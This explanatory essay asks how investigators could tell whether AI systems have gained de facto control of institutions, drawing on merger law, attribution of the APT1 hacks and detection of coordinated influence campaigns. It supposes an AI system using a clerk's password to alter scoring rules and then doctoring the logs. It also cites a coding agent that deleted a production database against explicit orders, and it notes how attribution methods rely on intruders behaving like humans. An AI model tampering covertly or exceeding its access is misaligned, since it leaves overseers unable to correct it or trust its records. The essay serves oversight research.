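# How humans could tell whether AI systems had acquired de facto control

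## What does it mean for AI systems to hold de facto control?

De facto control is the power to settle outcomes in practice, with or without formal authority, which is the legal right to settle them through acts such as a minister's signature, a board's vote or a judge's order. Usually the same people have both. When different people hold them, the official record rarely shows it, because whoever has the title keeps signing. Regents and favourites have held power under monarchs, and some company boards take orders from someone who isn't named on the register. AI systems now rank options, draft decisions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. They could come to steer a government, a company or some other institution while humans keep all their titles.

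Suppose a ministry awards 2,000 contracts a year. An AI system reads every bid, draws up a shortlist, scores the bids on it and drafts the reasons that the ministry must give to the losers. An official checks each file and signs it. By law the official decides, and the minister answers for the decision in parliament. If officials sign 1,960 of the 2,000 files (98%) exactly as the system drafted them, this could mean that the system has taken control, or that it drafts the files well and the officials agree with it. Distinguishing the two requires a definition of control based on more than the rate of agreement. Company law has had such definitions for decades.

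### How company law tests for control

Merger regulators need to know who actually runs a company, since a buyer could otherwise avoid review by acquiring influence instead of a majority of the shares. Article 3 of the EU Merger Regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2004) defines control as the "possibility of exercising decisive influence" on a business. That possibility may come from rights, contracts or any other means, in law or in fact. The regulation covers only lasting changes of control.

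The European Commission (2021) explains how it applies the test in a notice dating from 2008. Its main example of de facto control is a minority shareholder. Suppose one investor holds 40% of the shares and thousands of small owners hold the rest. If the owners of only 70% of the shares vote, the investor casts 57% of the votes (40 of every 70) and wins every ordinary motion. The Commission looks at attendance in past years, and if the pattern is likely to last, it treats that investor as the sole controller, even though the investor owns less than half the shares.

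Under the notice, a controller need not have used its influence, but it must have a real possibility of doing so. Control can also pass to a party without anyone intending it and without that party doing anything, for instance when another shareholder leaves. Control means power over strategic matters such as the budget, the business plan, major investments and the choice of senior managers, and a controller can leave the daily running of the firm to others. A shareholder that can block strategic decisions but cannot impose any also has control, which the Commission calls "negative" control. The ministry's AI system has something close to a veto when it leaves a bidder off the shortlist, since no official will look at that bid. However, a company that hires a contractor to run its computers has normally just bought a service, even if the contractor directs some of the company's own staff.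 Economic dependence on a supplier amounts to control only in exceptional circumstances, where important long-term supply agreements or credit are combined with structural links.

In British law, section 251 of the Companies Act 2006 defines a "shadow director" as a person on whose directions or instructions the directors are "accustomed to act". That standard is quite hard to meet, as Witney points out in a paper on the duties of shadow directors. A person does not become a shadow director just because the directors seek their advice, or follow their instructions once or occasionally. Under section 251, nobody becomes a shadow director "by reason only" that the directors act on advice that person gives in a professional capacity.

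The exception helps to separate a controller from an adviser whom people usually follow. A board may follow its tax lawyer's advice ninety-nine times in a hundred and remain in charge. The statute gives no reason for the exception, but one is easy to infer. The directors chose the lawyer and asked the question, and they can get a second opinion or refuse the advice and take the risk, as they do on the hundredth occasion. The words "by reason only" limit the exception to advice, so it doesn't protect a lawyer who has begun to give orders. The 98% in the ministry therefore doesn't show whether the officials are taking good advice or have become "accustomed to act" on instructions.

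Under both laws, whoever holds control behind the scenes must be a person or a business, and an AI system is neither. A court would look for whoever was behind the software, and people could indeed control an institution through an AI system, but that is a separate possibility. The legal tests are useful here as descriptions of fact. Similarly, *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) calls certain advanced AI systems "de facto centers of power" to describe their function, without implying that the software is a person. Its evidence doesn't fully support that description, though. Its examples of systems that screen job applicants, determine loan approvals and execute trades with minimal human involvement show how much work institutions have handed over, but not whether the people responsible could have had a different result if they had wanted one.

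### A working test

Together the legal tests suggest three conditions for saying that an AI system controls an institution, or part of one:

1. Divergence: where the system's output and the judgement of the responsible humans differ, the outcome follows the system.
2. Importance: this holds for decisions that matter.
3. Recovery: the humans could not take the decisions back at a tolerable cost.

Divergence comes first because agreement reveals little about who is in charge. Suppose that officials judge 100 files before they see the system's scores, and that they pick a different winner from the system in 20. If the final award matches the officials' original choice in 17 of those 20, the system is an adviser. If it matches the system's choice in 17, the officials may have lost control, or they may simply have taken advice. They have taken advice if they read the system's reasons, checked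 them against the bids and changed their minds, but not if they still disagreed and signed because an override meant a long form and an awkward meeting. The case is harder when an official never forms a view. No disagreement then appears, so divergence has to mean a difference from what the official would have decided after reviewing the whole file. The same applies to bidders the system left off the shortlist, whom the official may never have considered.

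How important a decision is depends on the Commission's distinction between strategy and daily business. If 1,900 of the contracts are for stationery and van hire, the system could decide all of them and ministers would still run the ministry. Control depends on who decides the other 100, for a port or a hospital records system, and who can change the scoring rules, which shape every later award much as a business plan shapes a company's year.

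Some aspects of recovery can be measured, such as whether a ministry has enough staff to work without the system. If scoring a contract by hand takes two working days, 2,000 contracts take 4,000 days, or a year's work for about 19 officials working 210 days each. A ministry that still employs 19 trained evaluators can switch the system off at short notice. A ministry that kept three can score only about 315 contracts a year, which delays the rest and the roads and medicines they pay for. How much disruption is tolerable is a political judgement, and two honest investigators could disagree about it.

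Influence, dependence and control are therefore three different findings. An AI system has influence if some awards would come out differently without it, as is true of any useful adviser. An institution depends on a system if it cannot do without it. It can depend on a system that decides nothing, as ministries depend on payroll software and electricity. Control requires divergence, importance and recovery together. Dependence is still worth monitoring, because an institution that cannot do without a system has lost the easiest way to resist it, which is to stop using it.

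One objection to the recovery condition is that temporary control is still control. A general who holds the palace for a week has controlled the country for that week, and by the same reasoning a ministry that could switch its system off, but hasn't, is under the system's control in the meantime. The merger rules exclude temporary control, but that is because they deal with lasting changes in markets. Someone who only needs to know who is deciding this month can test only for divergence and importance, and should describe any control they find as temporary. Recovery matters because a ministry that fails this condition cannot correct the mistake once somebody has noticed it.

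### Two routes to control

On the covert agent route, an AI system gains control by acting without authority and hiding it. In the ministry, the system might use a clerk's password to change the scoring rules and then alter the log. On the delegation route, the system gains control because people give it access and defer to it. Officials read fewer files each year, the evaluators retire, and the shortlist becomes the final decision. Each step is approved in writing, so an investigator who looks only for unauthorised acts will find none.

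*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) contrasts active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight, with passive loss of control, in which competitive pressure and trust lead people to delegate important decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also covers both. The first paper concentrates on AI systems that seek power, on the grounds that a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. That is a good reason to worry about resistance, but delegation warrants no less concern, because it can be just as hard to undo once nobody remembers how to do the work.

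Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument about delegation in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well now, but that nothing guarantees this will continue. People keep these systems serving their interests partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without noticing, because the systems cannot run without human work. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has reason to educate them and keep them more or less willing, and a soldier can refuse an order. If AI systems took over the work, people would lose that second kind of influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens because they do not need their taxes. Elections might continue while politicians turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass,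 how to write them and even what the law is.

This can happen without any AI system plotting it. Firms delegate to AI because they would otherwise lose to rivals that do, and states delegate for much the same reason. Kulveit and colleagues think that attempts by the state to correct the economy, or by voters to correct the state, can backfire. For example, if the government supports everyone who has lost their job, citizens come to depend on the government while it no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs.

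The argument depends on AI replacing people across almost all roles, where earlier machines replaced them in only some. It also depends on people failing to use their remaining influence while they still have it. Kulveit and colleagues support both steps with incentives and historical parallels, and they propose ways to measure the drift but have not yet measured it. They also consider a far larger scale than one ministry. A parliament could send new evaluators into a single ministry that had lost its own, but it would have none to send if every ministry had lost theirs. At any scale, relative disempowerment can occur alongside economic growth, less crime and better public services, so an institution's good performance is not evidence that humans control it.

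### A line or a matter of degree?

AI researchers mostly discuss "loss of control", a state in which an AI system operates outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, describes systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes a stricter wording from the same review, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The review judged in February 2026 that systems then lacked the capabilities for this. In August, the Singapore Consensus noted that AI systems were using limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. It classed this as evidence about component capabilities, not as evidence that the systems could cause full loss of control.

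The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models sets a much lower bar than the expert review, requiring only that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a coding system that wiped an entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The code's definition covers this case because the users failed to direct the system reliably, but the expert review's definition does not, because they easily regained control.

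Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The scale measures severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). From 130 works they extracted 40 scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the damage in dollars. They set the upper limit of deviation at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events.

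Stix and colleagues warn that the boundaries are inexact. A bigger difficulty for a case like the ministry is that they used a single estimate of economic damage for both axes, so no scenario can score high on persistence and low on severity. A ministry far along the delegation route should score that way, because the contracts go out on time and nobody loses a billion dollars, but nobody can take the decisions back. Stix and colleagues also leave human disempowerment out of scope because of its "uncertain nature".

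People also disagree about whether control has a threshold or is a matter of degree. Part of the case for a threshold is practical, since a regulator either opens an investigation or does not. Another part is that some changes are abrupt. The investor with 40% of the shares loses a little influence with each extra voter, but loses the assured majority all at once when attendance reaches 80%. The ministry could lose its ability to recover control just as suddenly, in the week when its last trained evaluator leaves.

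*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It treats control as a matter of degree that varies with who has it and at what level. A minister might lose any say over who wins the cleaning contracts and still decide how much the ministry spends. Under this definition, humans can also lose control without an AI system gaining it, which matters for any accusation against the system. If a minister orders more awards to small firms and nothing has changed two years later, the minister has lost control of that goal, even if the cause is a muddled database that favours nobody. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also treats loss of control as a matter of degree, with a series of warning levels that starts at 0, meaning normal operation with no observed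 indicators.

An investigator can use both views by measuring degree separately for each class of decision and using the word "control" only for classes that meet all three conditions. This is consistent with the merger rules, under which control can cover all or part of a business. In the ministry, the investigator might find that the AI system controls the shortlists for medical equipment, influences the scores for road building and has no influence over the budget. Whether that amounts to control of the ministry depends on how much of the ministry's actual work involves medical equipment.

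## How do investigators work out who carried out a cyberattack?

Suppose somebody logs in to the ministry's system with a clerk's password and changes the scoring rules. The log records the network address of the computer that made the change, but not who was at the keyboard, who employed them or who wanted the rules changed. Attribution is the reasoned judgement of who or what caused an event. To reach it, investigators have to work from the machine to the operator, then to the organisation and finally to the sponsor. They have been doing this for cyberattacks since at least the 1990s.

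Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide the work into three levels. On the tactical level, investigators ask how the intruders got in and what they did there. On the operational level, they ask what kind of attack it was and what sort of attacker could have mounted it, which requires knowledge of politics as well as computers. On the strategic level, they ask who is responsible and why. Identifying the machine is part of the tactical level, identifying the operator and the organisation falls mostly in between, and identifying the sponsor is part of the strategic level. Uncertainty usually grows from the tactical level to the strategic. Investigators can establish from files and logs how an intruder got in, but they can rarely establish a motive that way, so they have to form hypotheses about it and test them.

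### Evidence at each step

To identify the machines, investigators collect malware, network addresses and server names. They can recognise a known piece of malware by its hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that stays the same unless the file changes. However, intruders often route their traffic through other people's computers, so the address in the ministry's log might belong to someone who doesn't know their machine is being used. A rented server is more helpful because the hosting company may have registration details and logs.

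Attackers give themselves away through their working hours, language and mistakes. The security firm CrowdStrike traced one campaign to Russia because the attackers had packaged most of their malware during Russian working hours. Another firm, Kaspersky, found malware written on computers set to Spanish, with an encryption key apparently named after a Spanish curse. Rid and Buchanan, who describe both cases, warn that attackers can easily fake such traces to frame somebody else (a false flag). A careless slip is better evidence. The man who ran Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he had used years earlier to ask for technical help. That earlier request included an email address with his real name.

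Investigators often identify the organisation behind an attack by first identifying one person. A victim can identify an air force from the markings on its jets without knowing the pilot, but hackers have no such markings. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a CrowdStrike researcher, used registration data to connect the nickname "cpyy" to a man called Chen Ping. Hartley then found Chen's online photo album, which had a folder named "office", and matched the buildings in the pictures to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing, although they report that some leading security firms are more sceptical of research into online personas.

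Investigators also consider what the attackers targeted and what resources they needed. Stolen card numbers suggest criminals, while stolen military plans suggest an intelligence agency. The makers of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, must have tested it on centrifuges of the same model, which few governments and probably no private group could have done.

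Investigators may identify the organisation behind an attack without knowing who sponsored it. Hackers can take on private work, and a government can hire a criminal gang or merely tolerate it. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who discover that local Shia activists carried out an attack and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran ordered it. The best evidence about orders usually comes from outside the victim's network, from intercepted calls or human sources, which few private firms have. American investigators used both in the Moonlight Maze case, after intruders broke into the US Defense Department, NASA and other bodies in the late 1990s. They also checked old overhead images of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment. They attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty, which the digital traces alone had not allowed.

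Doubts at each step also add up. Suppose an investigator is 95% sure of the machine, 90% sure of the operator if the machine is right, 80% sure of the organisation if the operator is right, and 70% sure of the sponsor if the organisation is right. The chance that all four are right is about 48%. An informant who heard the sponsor give the order could raise that figure a great deal, because the informant's evidence doesn't depend on the first three steps.

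### Grouping intrusions before naming anyone

Investigators often have many break-ins to explain and no known culprits, so they start by working out which break-ins are related. A widely used method comes from *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013), a technical report for the US Defense Department. The model gives every event in an intrusion four core features, drawn as the corners of a diamond: an adversary uses a capability (such as malware) over some infrastructure (such as a server or a domain name) against a victim. The adversary is usually unknown when someone discovers the intrusion.

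An analyst can follow the lines between the corners from one finding to the next. For example, an analyst might find malware on the ministry's server, extract the domain name it contacts, and discover that a hospital's computers have contacted the same domain. The hospital is then a second victim, and its logs may point to further servers and tools. The analyst gives each feature its own confidence value, so that a firm finding about the malware doesn't make a guess about the adversary look more certain than it is. Caltagirone and colleagues also distinguish the adversary's operator, who does the hacking, from its customer, who benefits.

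To form a cluster, analysts first decide what question they want to answer, because the features that reveal a shared operator may differ from those that reveal a shared programmer. They then choose the relevant features, weight them and group the events that match. In one example from Caltagirone and colleagues, two break-ins belong together if they follow the same three-step procedure and share a network address and a malware hash. Analysts then add new events, study the cluster and periodically redefine it.

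The main danger is that one break-in wrongly added to a cluster brings in others. Two unrelated gangs may rent space from the same hosting company. If an analyst puts them in one cluster, the second gang's tools become part of the cluster's definition and attract more unrelated break-ins. An appendix to *APT1* (2013), the security firm Mandiant's study of one such cluster, explains that the firm limits this risk by giving more weight to rarer traces. It gives little weight to a tool that anyone can download and much more to a custom-built one, though a custom-built tool is generally not enough by itself. Rid and Buchanan add that the Diamond Model's mathematical notation may suggest more precision than the method has.

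### Mandiant's case against Unit 61398

APT1 stands for "advanced persistent threat" number one. Mandiant reported that the group had stolen data from 141 organisations in 20 industries since 2006, and that it stayed in a victim's network for about a year on average. In February 2013 Mandiant publicly identified the group as Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, a signals intelligence unit based in the Pudong district of Shanghai.

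The technical evidence was strong. APT1 reached its victims through hijacked computers, and Mandiant could observe some of these. Over two years it recorded 1,905 logins from 832 addresses, of which 788 belonged to four large networks in Shanghai. In 97% of the sessions, the intruder's keyboard was set to the simplified Chinese used on the mainland. VOA reported that China's state news agency, Xinhua, objected that hackers often route their attacks through foreign computers. That objection is valid for an address in a victim's log, but Mandiant had looked behind the first relay. When the intruders used a forwarding tool on a hijacked computer, they had to type in the address to receive the traffic, and 613 of the 614 addresses they entered were in the same Shanghai networks. The Shanghai machines could have been relays as well, but then somebody would have had to impersonate Chinese hackers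 for years without a mistake, in places where victims don't normally look.

Mandiant traced three of APT1's operators. The first, UglyGorilla, asked a professor on a Chinese military website in January 2004 whether China had "cyber troops". He used the nickname Greenfield there, but had signed up with an email address that contained the name UglyGorilla. Later that year he used the same address to register a domain that APT1 went on to use, and in 2007 he signed a piece of its malware. A hacking forum's leaked user list showed that he had opened his account from one of the Shanghai networks, and on another site he gave his name as Wang Dong. The second operator, DOTA, received a verification code on a Shanghai mobile number and entered it within seconds, so he probably had the phone with him. The third, SuperHard, wrote tools and gave his location as Pudong. Mandiant thought his name was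 Mei Qiang but couldn't tell which of several people with that name he was. Together the three trails make it very likely that Chinese speakers in Shanghai worked on APT1's tools and infrastructure, but they don't include a record of who paid these men.

To identify the organisation behind APT1, Mandiant looked for similarities between the group and Unit 61398. APT1 worked mostly against English-speaking targets, and Unit 61398 recruited people with English and computing skills. APT1 seemed to need dozens or hundreds of operators, and the unit appeared to have hundreds or thousands of staff. Both were in Shanghai. An internal memo from China Telecom, a state-owned company, showed that the company was giving the unit special access for fibre-optic cable in the name of national defence.

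Critics attacked this part hardest. The most persistent was Jeffrey Carr, who ran the security company Taia Global. Carr (2013), in *More on Mandiant's APT1 Report*, pointed out that Intel, NEC and many other technology firms had premises within eight miles of the unit, and that the same China Unicom cables would serve them all. He listed geographical errors, such as a company described as "across the river" from the unit that was 33 kilometres away, and said that Mandiant had based its estimate of 2,000 staff on a building that was the unit's pre-school. The Internet Governance Project, in *China, the US and cybersecurity* (2013), thought that 20 to 30 people could have run the whole operation.

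Two of Mandiant's parallels are weaker than they look. Mandiant noted that APT1 had attacked four of the seven industries that China's five-year plan called strategic. In *Mandiant's APT1 "Mission" problem* (2013), Carr replied that such plans are far too general to reveal what a state is after. APT1 also stole from 20 industries, so it would probably have hit several of the seven even if the plan hadn't guided it. The memo is good evidence that the unit was important and had its own cables, but it doesn't connect the unit to the addresses that APT1 used. It concerns China Telecom, whereas the four networks behind most of the logins belonged to its competitor China Unicom.

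DOTA's password was the closest thing to a direct link to Unit 61398. He often used "2j3c1k", which Mandiant read as Chinese shorthand for second bureau (*ju*), third division (*chu*), first section (*ke*). Unit 61398 is the second bureau of its department. This reading may well be right, but other parts of the army's general staff number their offices in the same way.

Mandiant had the least evidence about who sponsored APT1. It argued that China watches the internet so closely that its government must have known about the group, and probably cooperated fully with it. Knowing about the group would not prove that anyone in Beijing chose the targets. But orders from above become much more likely if APT1 was an army unit, so the case for state sponsorship depended almost entirely on showing that it was.

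### Testing the rival explanations

Mandiant's conclusion allowed only two possibilities. Either APT1 was Unit 61398, or a secret organisation of mainland Chinese speakers was doing the same kind of work right outside the unit's gates. Carr, in *Mandiant APT1 Report Has Critical Analytic Flaws*, argued that there were many more, and that Mandiant should have tested them by analysis of competing hypotheses, a procedure that Richards Heuer developed for intelligence analysts. He later acknowledged that Mandiant had considered some alternatives. According to Dhami et al. (2019), the procedure is meant to counter confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already believes. It has eight steps:

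1. List the possible hypotheses, with help from people who think differently. Heuer warns in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* that people are poor at thinking of them all.
2. List the important evidence and arguments for and against each.
3. Draw a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, and mark whether each item fits each hypothesis.
4. Remove any item that fits every hypothesis equally well, since it cannot help to choose between them, and reconsider the list of hypotheses.
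5. Draw tentative conclusions by trying to disprove each hypothesis.
6. Find the few items on which the answer depends, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the losers.
8. Name future events that would show that the conclusion needs to change.

In *Who Are The Players in China's Targeting of Foreign Technology IP?* (2013), Carr suggested foreign intelligence services and professional hackers working through Chinese servers as alternatives. Adding a different Chinese state body gives four hypotheses, and one could score Mandiant's evidence like this:

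| Evidence | Unit 61398 | Another Chinese state body | Professional criminals | Foreign service posing as Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logins from Shanghai with Chinese keyboards | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits only if staged for years |
| Years of stealing documents but no money | Fits | Fits | Counts against, unless they sold the data | Fits |
| UglyGorilla's trail from 2004 | Fits | Fits | Fits | Counts against |
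| Victims in four of seven strategic industries | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The password "2j3c1k" | Fits | Fits, if military | Counts against | Fits only if planted |

The fourth row fits every hypothesis, so it doesn't help choose between them. The foreign service hypothesis fits the evidence badly, mainly because the service would have had to start building UglyGorilla's identity two years before the first known theft. His trail is therefore one of the items to check again under step 6. The criminal hypothesis fits somewhat better, but criminals would need a buyer for enormous quantities of blueprints and emails. The first two columns are almost identical, so Mandiant's evidence supported blaming the Chinese state much more firmly than blaming this particular unit. Proof of where one of the operators worked could have distinguished between those two hypotheses.

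*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, criticizes Heuer's approach for blaming failures on psychological bias and ignoring errors of logic. The table above has a related weakness. "Fits" can mean anything from barely possible to nearly certain, so an analyst can be generous to a favourite hypothesis.

### The indictment of 2014

In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five men they identified as officers of Unit 61398. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Indictment of PLA officers*, calls this the first US indictment of state-sponsored hackers. According to the Justice Department's summary, reprinted by Fox Business in *Full Text*, three of the men hacked or tried to hack American organisations, and the other two managed infrastructure such as domain accounts. One of the three was Wang Dong, and Mandiant had already traced the alias UglyGorilla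 to that name.

The indictment also described, as Rid and Buchanan recount, how the group's operators set their malware to check for instructions only during working hours and switched this off at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. The schedule matched business hours in Shanghai. This suggests salaried staff rather than a loose band of criminals, but a different state body in the city would keep the same hours, as would an office in Singapore or Taipei, which share Shanghai's time zone.

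The prosecutors claimed that the five were serving officers, which Mandiant had lacked the evidence to prove. However, they published little evidence for this claim, and Rid and Buchanan note that the indictment contained less forensic detail than Mandiant's study. The US government has intelligence sources that no security firm can match, so its claim deserves more weight than the same claim from a security firm, but outsiders could not check it. An indictment is also only an accusation, which prosecutors must still prove at trial.

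The critics' objection was narrow. Carr had no doubt that China spied on a massive scale, and the Internet Governance Project accepted that some part of the Chinese government had ordered the operation or agreed to it. Thinkst (2013), a security company, worried that if this became the standard of proof, rival explanations of future attacks would meet it too. The indictment made Mandiant's answer considerably more likely but did not settle the complaint about the standard of proof. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, finds that states have since become better at attribution and that much of the significant activity now has a named culprit, although the number of culprits named does not show how often the names were right.

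### What the method assumes about the intruder

Rid and Buchanan observe that the most convincing published evidence generally came from an operator's mistake or failure to consider what traces a method would leave. They expect such mistakes to continue because people reliably make them. Much of the investigators' method depends on intruders being people, or at least behaving like them.

Human intruders sleep, go to lunch and take weekends off, so investigators can infer their time zone from when they are active. They can also take time to recover from being exposed. After Mandiant exposed APT1, the activity it had described stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal for months, as one might expect of a team that has to replace its tools and servers.

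Investigators also rely on attackers having motives they can understand. Caltagirone and colleagues treat it as an axiom that adversaries attack to satisfy their needs, and analysts look at what an intruder took and ask who would want it. This method works for blueprints and card numbers, but less well if the intruder wants something that no known government, company or criminal would.

Investigators cluster intrusions by the intruders' habits. Intruders reuse servers and code because new ones take time and money, and some sign their work, as UglyGorilla did. Mandiant treats these habits as clues to a set of individuals because it holds that a threat group is "ultimately defined by people and not by methodology". If unrelated intruders all had the same habits, investigators could learn very little from the clusters.

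Finally, investigators need traces of an operator's personal life to link the operator to an organisation. UglyGorilla asked a professor a question, DOTA had to use a phone, and Chen Ping had an album of office photographs. Human intruders also have employers who keep staff records and colleagues who might talk to an informant, whereas an AI system acting on its own might have neither.

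## How are covert influence operations detected, and can their effect be measured?

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinions or decisions while hiding who is behind it. It may not involve a break-in, in which case investigators have no malware or stolen password to start from. Suppose the ministry holds an online consultation on its contract rules, and hundreds of comments ask it to drop a limit on how much work one supplier can win. Anyone is entitled to post such a comment, and many people may honestly agree with it. An investigator has to find out whether the commenters are acting independently and, if they aren't, whether their comments changed the rules.

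### Actors, behaviour and content

*Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) sorts the signs of online deception into three categories. Manipulative actors (A) knowingly deceive people and hide their identity. Deceptive behaviour (B) makes a few people look like many, through techniques such as automated accounts (bots) or paid commenters. Harmful content (C) includes false medical advice and doctored pictures. François holds that all three matter but that regulators exaggerate the role of content, probably because it is the easiest to see. Few users can tell who is behind a post or notice a pattern across thousands of posts.

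Investigators have good reasons to look at actors and behaviour before content. A covert campaign can consist entirely of true statements and lawful opinions, and people who make false claims often believe them. Focusing on behaviour also means a platform doesn't have to rule on anyone's politics. When Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019, it said it had acted because the people running them used fake accounts and coordinated with one another, not because of what they posted.

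The three kinds of evidence can also take very different amounts of time to establish. On 11 September 2014, a set of Twitter accounts spread news of a toxic leak at a chemical plant in Louisiana. As François recounts, officials soon realised that there was no leak. It became clear only later that the accounts were working together, and the platforms and the US government took a few more years to confirm that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" in St Petersburg, had run them.

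Independent researchers have particular trouble identifying who is behind an operation. A platform's staff can check which devices and network addresses an account uses, but outsiders mostly have only the public posts, and some platforms' rules forbid them to collect even those in bulk. Much of the published research therefore studies how accounts behave.

### Finding accounts that act together

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, start from the assumption that genuine users are more or less independent of each other, so that a surprising lack of independence suggests coordination. Their method has four steps:

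1. Guess what coordinated accounts would have in common, such as posting times, images or usernames, and collect that data. Leave out accounts with too little activity to judge.
2. Connect each account to the items it used.
3. Connect accounts to each other according to how many items they share, with less weight for popular items, and discard the weak connections.
4. Pick out the groups that are still connected and inspect them by hand.

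Suppose that 1,000 accounts post ten comments each, all in different half-hours, during the ministry's 30-day consultation. If everyone posted at random across all 1,440 half-hours in that period, two given accounts would have about a one in 800 million chance of posting in five or more of the same half-hours. A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs, so the analyst would expect to find no such pair. But work and sleep limit when people post. If everyone posted at random between six and ten in the evening, only 240 half-hours would be available, the chance would rise to about one in 110,000, and four or five pairs should match by accident.

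Now suppose the analyst finds 70 matching pairs. Four are scattered, as one would expect by chance. The other 66 all fall within one group of 12 accounts, in which every account matches every other (12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66). Chance is no longer a reasonable explanation for that group. It might be one person with 12 accounts, or 12 members of a trade association that emails them a reminder on certain evenings. To find out which, the analyst has to read the comments and investigate who holds the accounts.

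Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five sets of Twitter data. In one, they looked for accounts that had used the same username at different times. One group of six accounts had shared seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, apparently to collect political donations from both sides. In data on the Hong Kong protests, they compared the images that accounts posted and kept only the strongest 1% of connections. This left three suspicious clusters with 315 accounts, one in favour of the protests and two against. In related work on campaigns against the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer organisation, they linked accounts that had retweeted the same message within ten seconds of its appearance, according to *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021).

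Their data on the 2018 US midterm elections shows why the last step matters. They connected accounts that had posted an identical sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. The largest group on one day had 404 accounts, all of which had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that sent President Trump a tweet whenever somebody died from gun violence. The accounts were coordinated, but their holders may simply have installed an app whose cause they supported. A search for bots alone would also have missed most of the coordinated accounts in two of the three datasets where Pacheco and colleagues could check, because a bot detector rated those accounts as human-like.

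Pacheco and colleagues set strict thresholds and checked accounts by hand. Unlike in the consultation example, they did not calculate the odds of an accidental match, and they left a formal test against chance for later work. Even a formal test would not fully separate an operation from its audience, because real people join in. *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* (Starbird, Arif and Wilson, 2019) calls it a persistent challenge to distinguish orchestrated campaigns from the spontaneous behaviour of an online crowd.

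### How far a message travels

Once investigators have found an operation, they still don't know whether it worked. A framework published by the Carnegie Endowment (2020) adds two letters to the ABC, D for degree and E for effect. Degree is much easier to observe. In Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*, Ben Nimmo proposed in 2020 to grade operations by how far their messages have spread:

1. The message stays in one community on one platform.
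2. It reaches several platforms in one community, or several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media repeat it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people repeat it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

Researchers can apply the scale as soon as they find an operation, using evidence that others can check and without knowing what the operators were trying to achieve. The scale measures an operation's opportunity to influence people, but a celebrity can repeat a message to ten million people without changing anyone's mind. Even Category 6 doesn't always indicate an effect, since a call for violence qualifies even if nobody acts on it.

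The scale is also poor at grading operations that don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes this criticism, citing an operation that the AI company Anthropic exposed in April 2025, in which fake personas promoted political narratives for paying clients. Anthropic concluded that investigators also need ways to assess operations that build relationships and become part of communities. In the ministry, a fake expert who befriended the official responsible for the scoring rules might achieve more than a thousand comments would. The friendship would register on the scale only if the rules changed and somebody found out why.

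### Did the Russian accounts of 2016 change votes?

To measure an effect, researchers need to know who received the messages and what those people would have thought without them. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) came unusually close to meeting both requirements for the 2016 US presidential election. YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked them afterwards how they had voted. Eady and colleagues collected about 1.2 billion posts, covering every account these people followed over eight months, and used Twitter's own list to identify the Russian ones. They then tested whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their views more.

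Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one of the Russian campaign's posts in their feeds, but 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures. In the last month of the election campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans, few of whom needed persuading to vote for Donald Trump, received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did.

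Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight policy issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in their votes. A small study can miss a real effect, so they calculated how large an effect their data could rule out. For 17 of 18 measures of attitude, they ruled out effects larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual conventions of social science. For votes, their best estimate was that exposure had lowered support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% range from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78.

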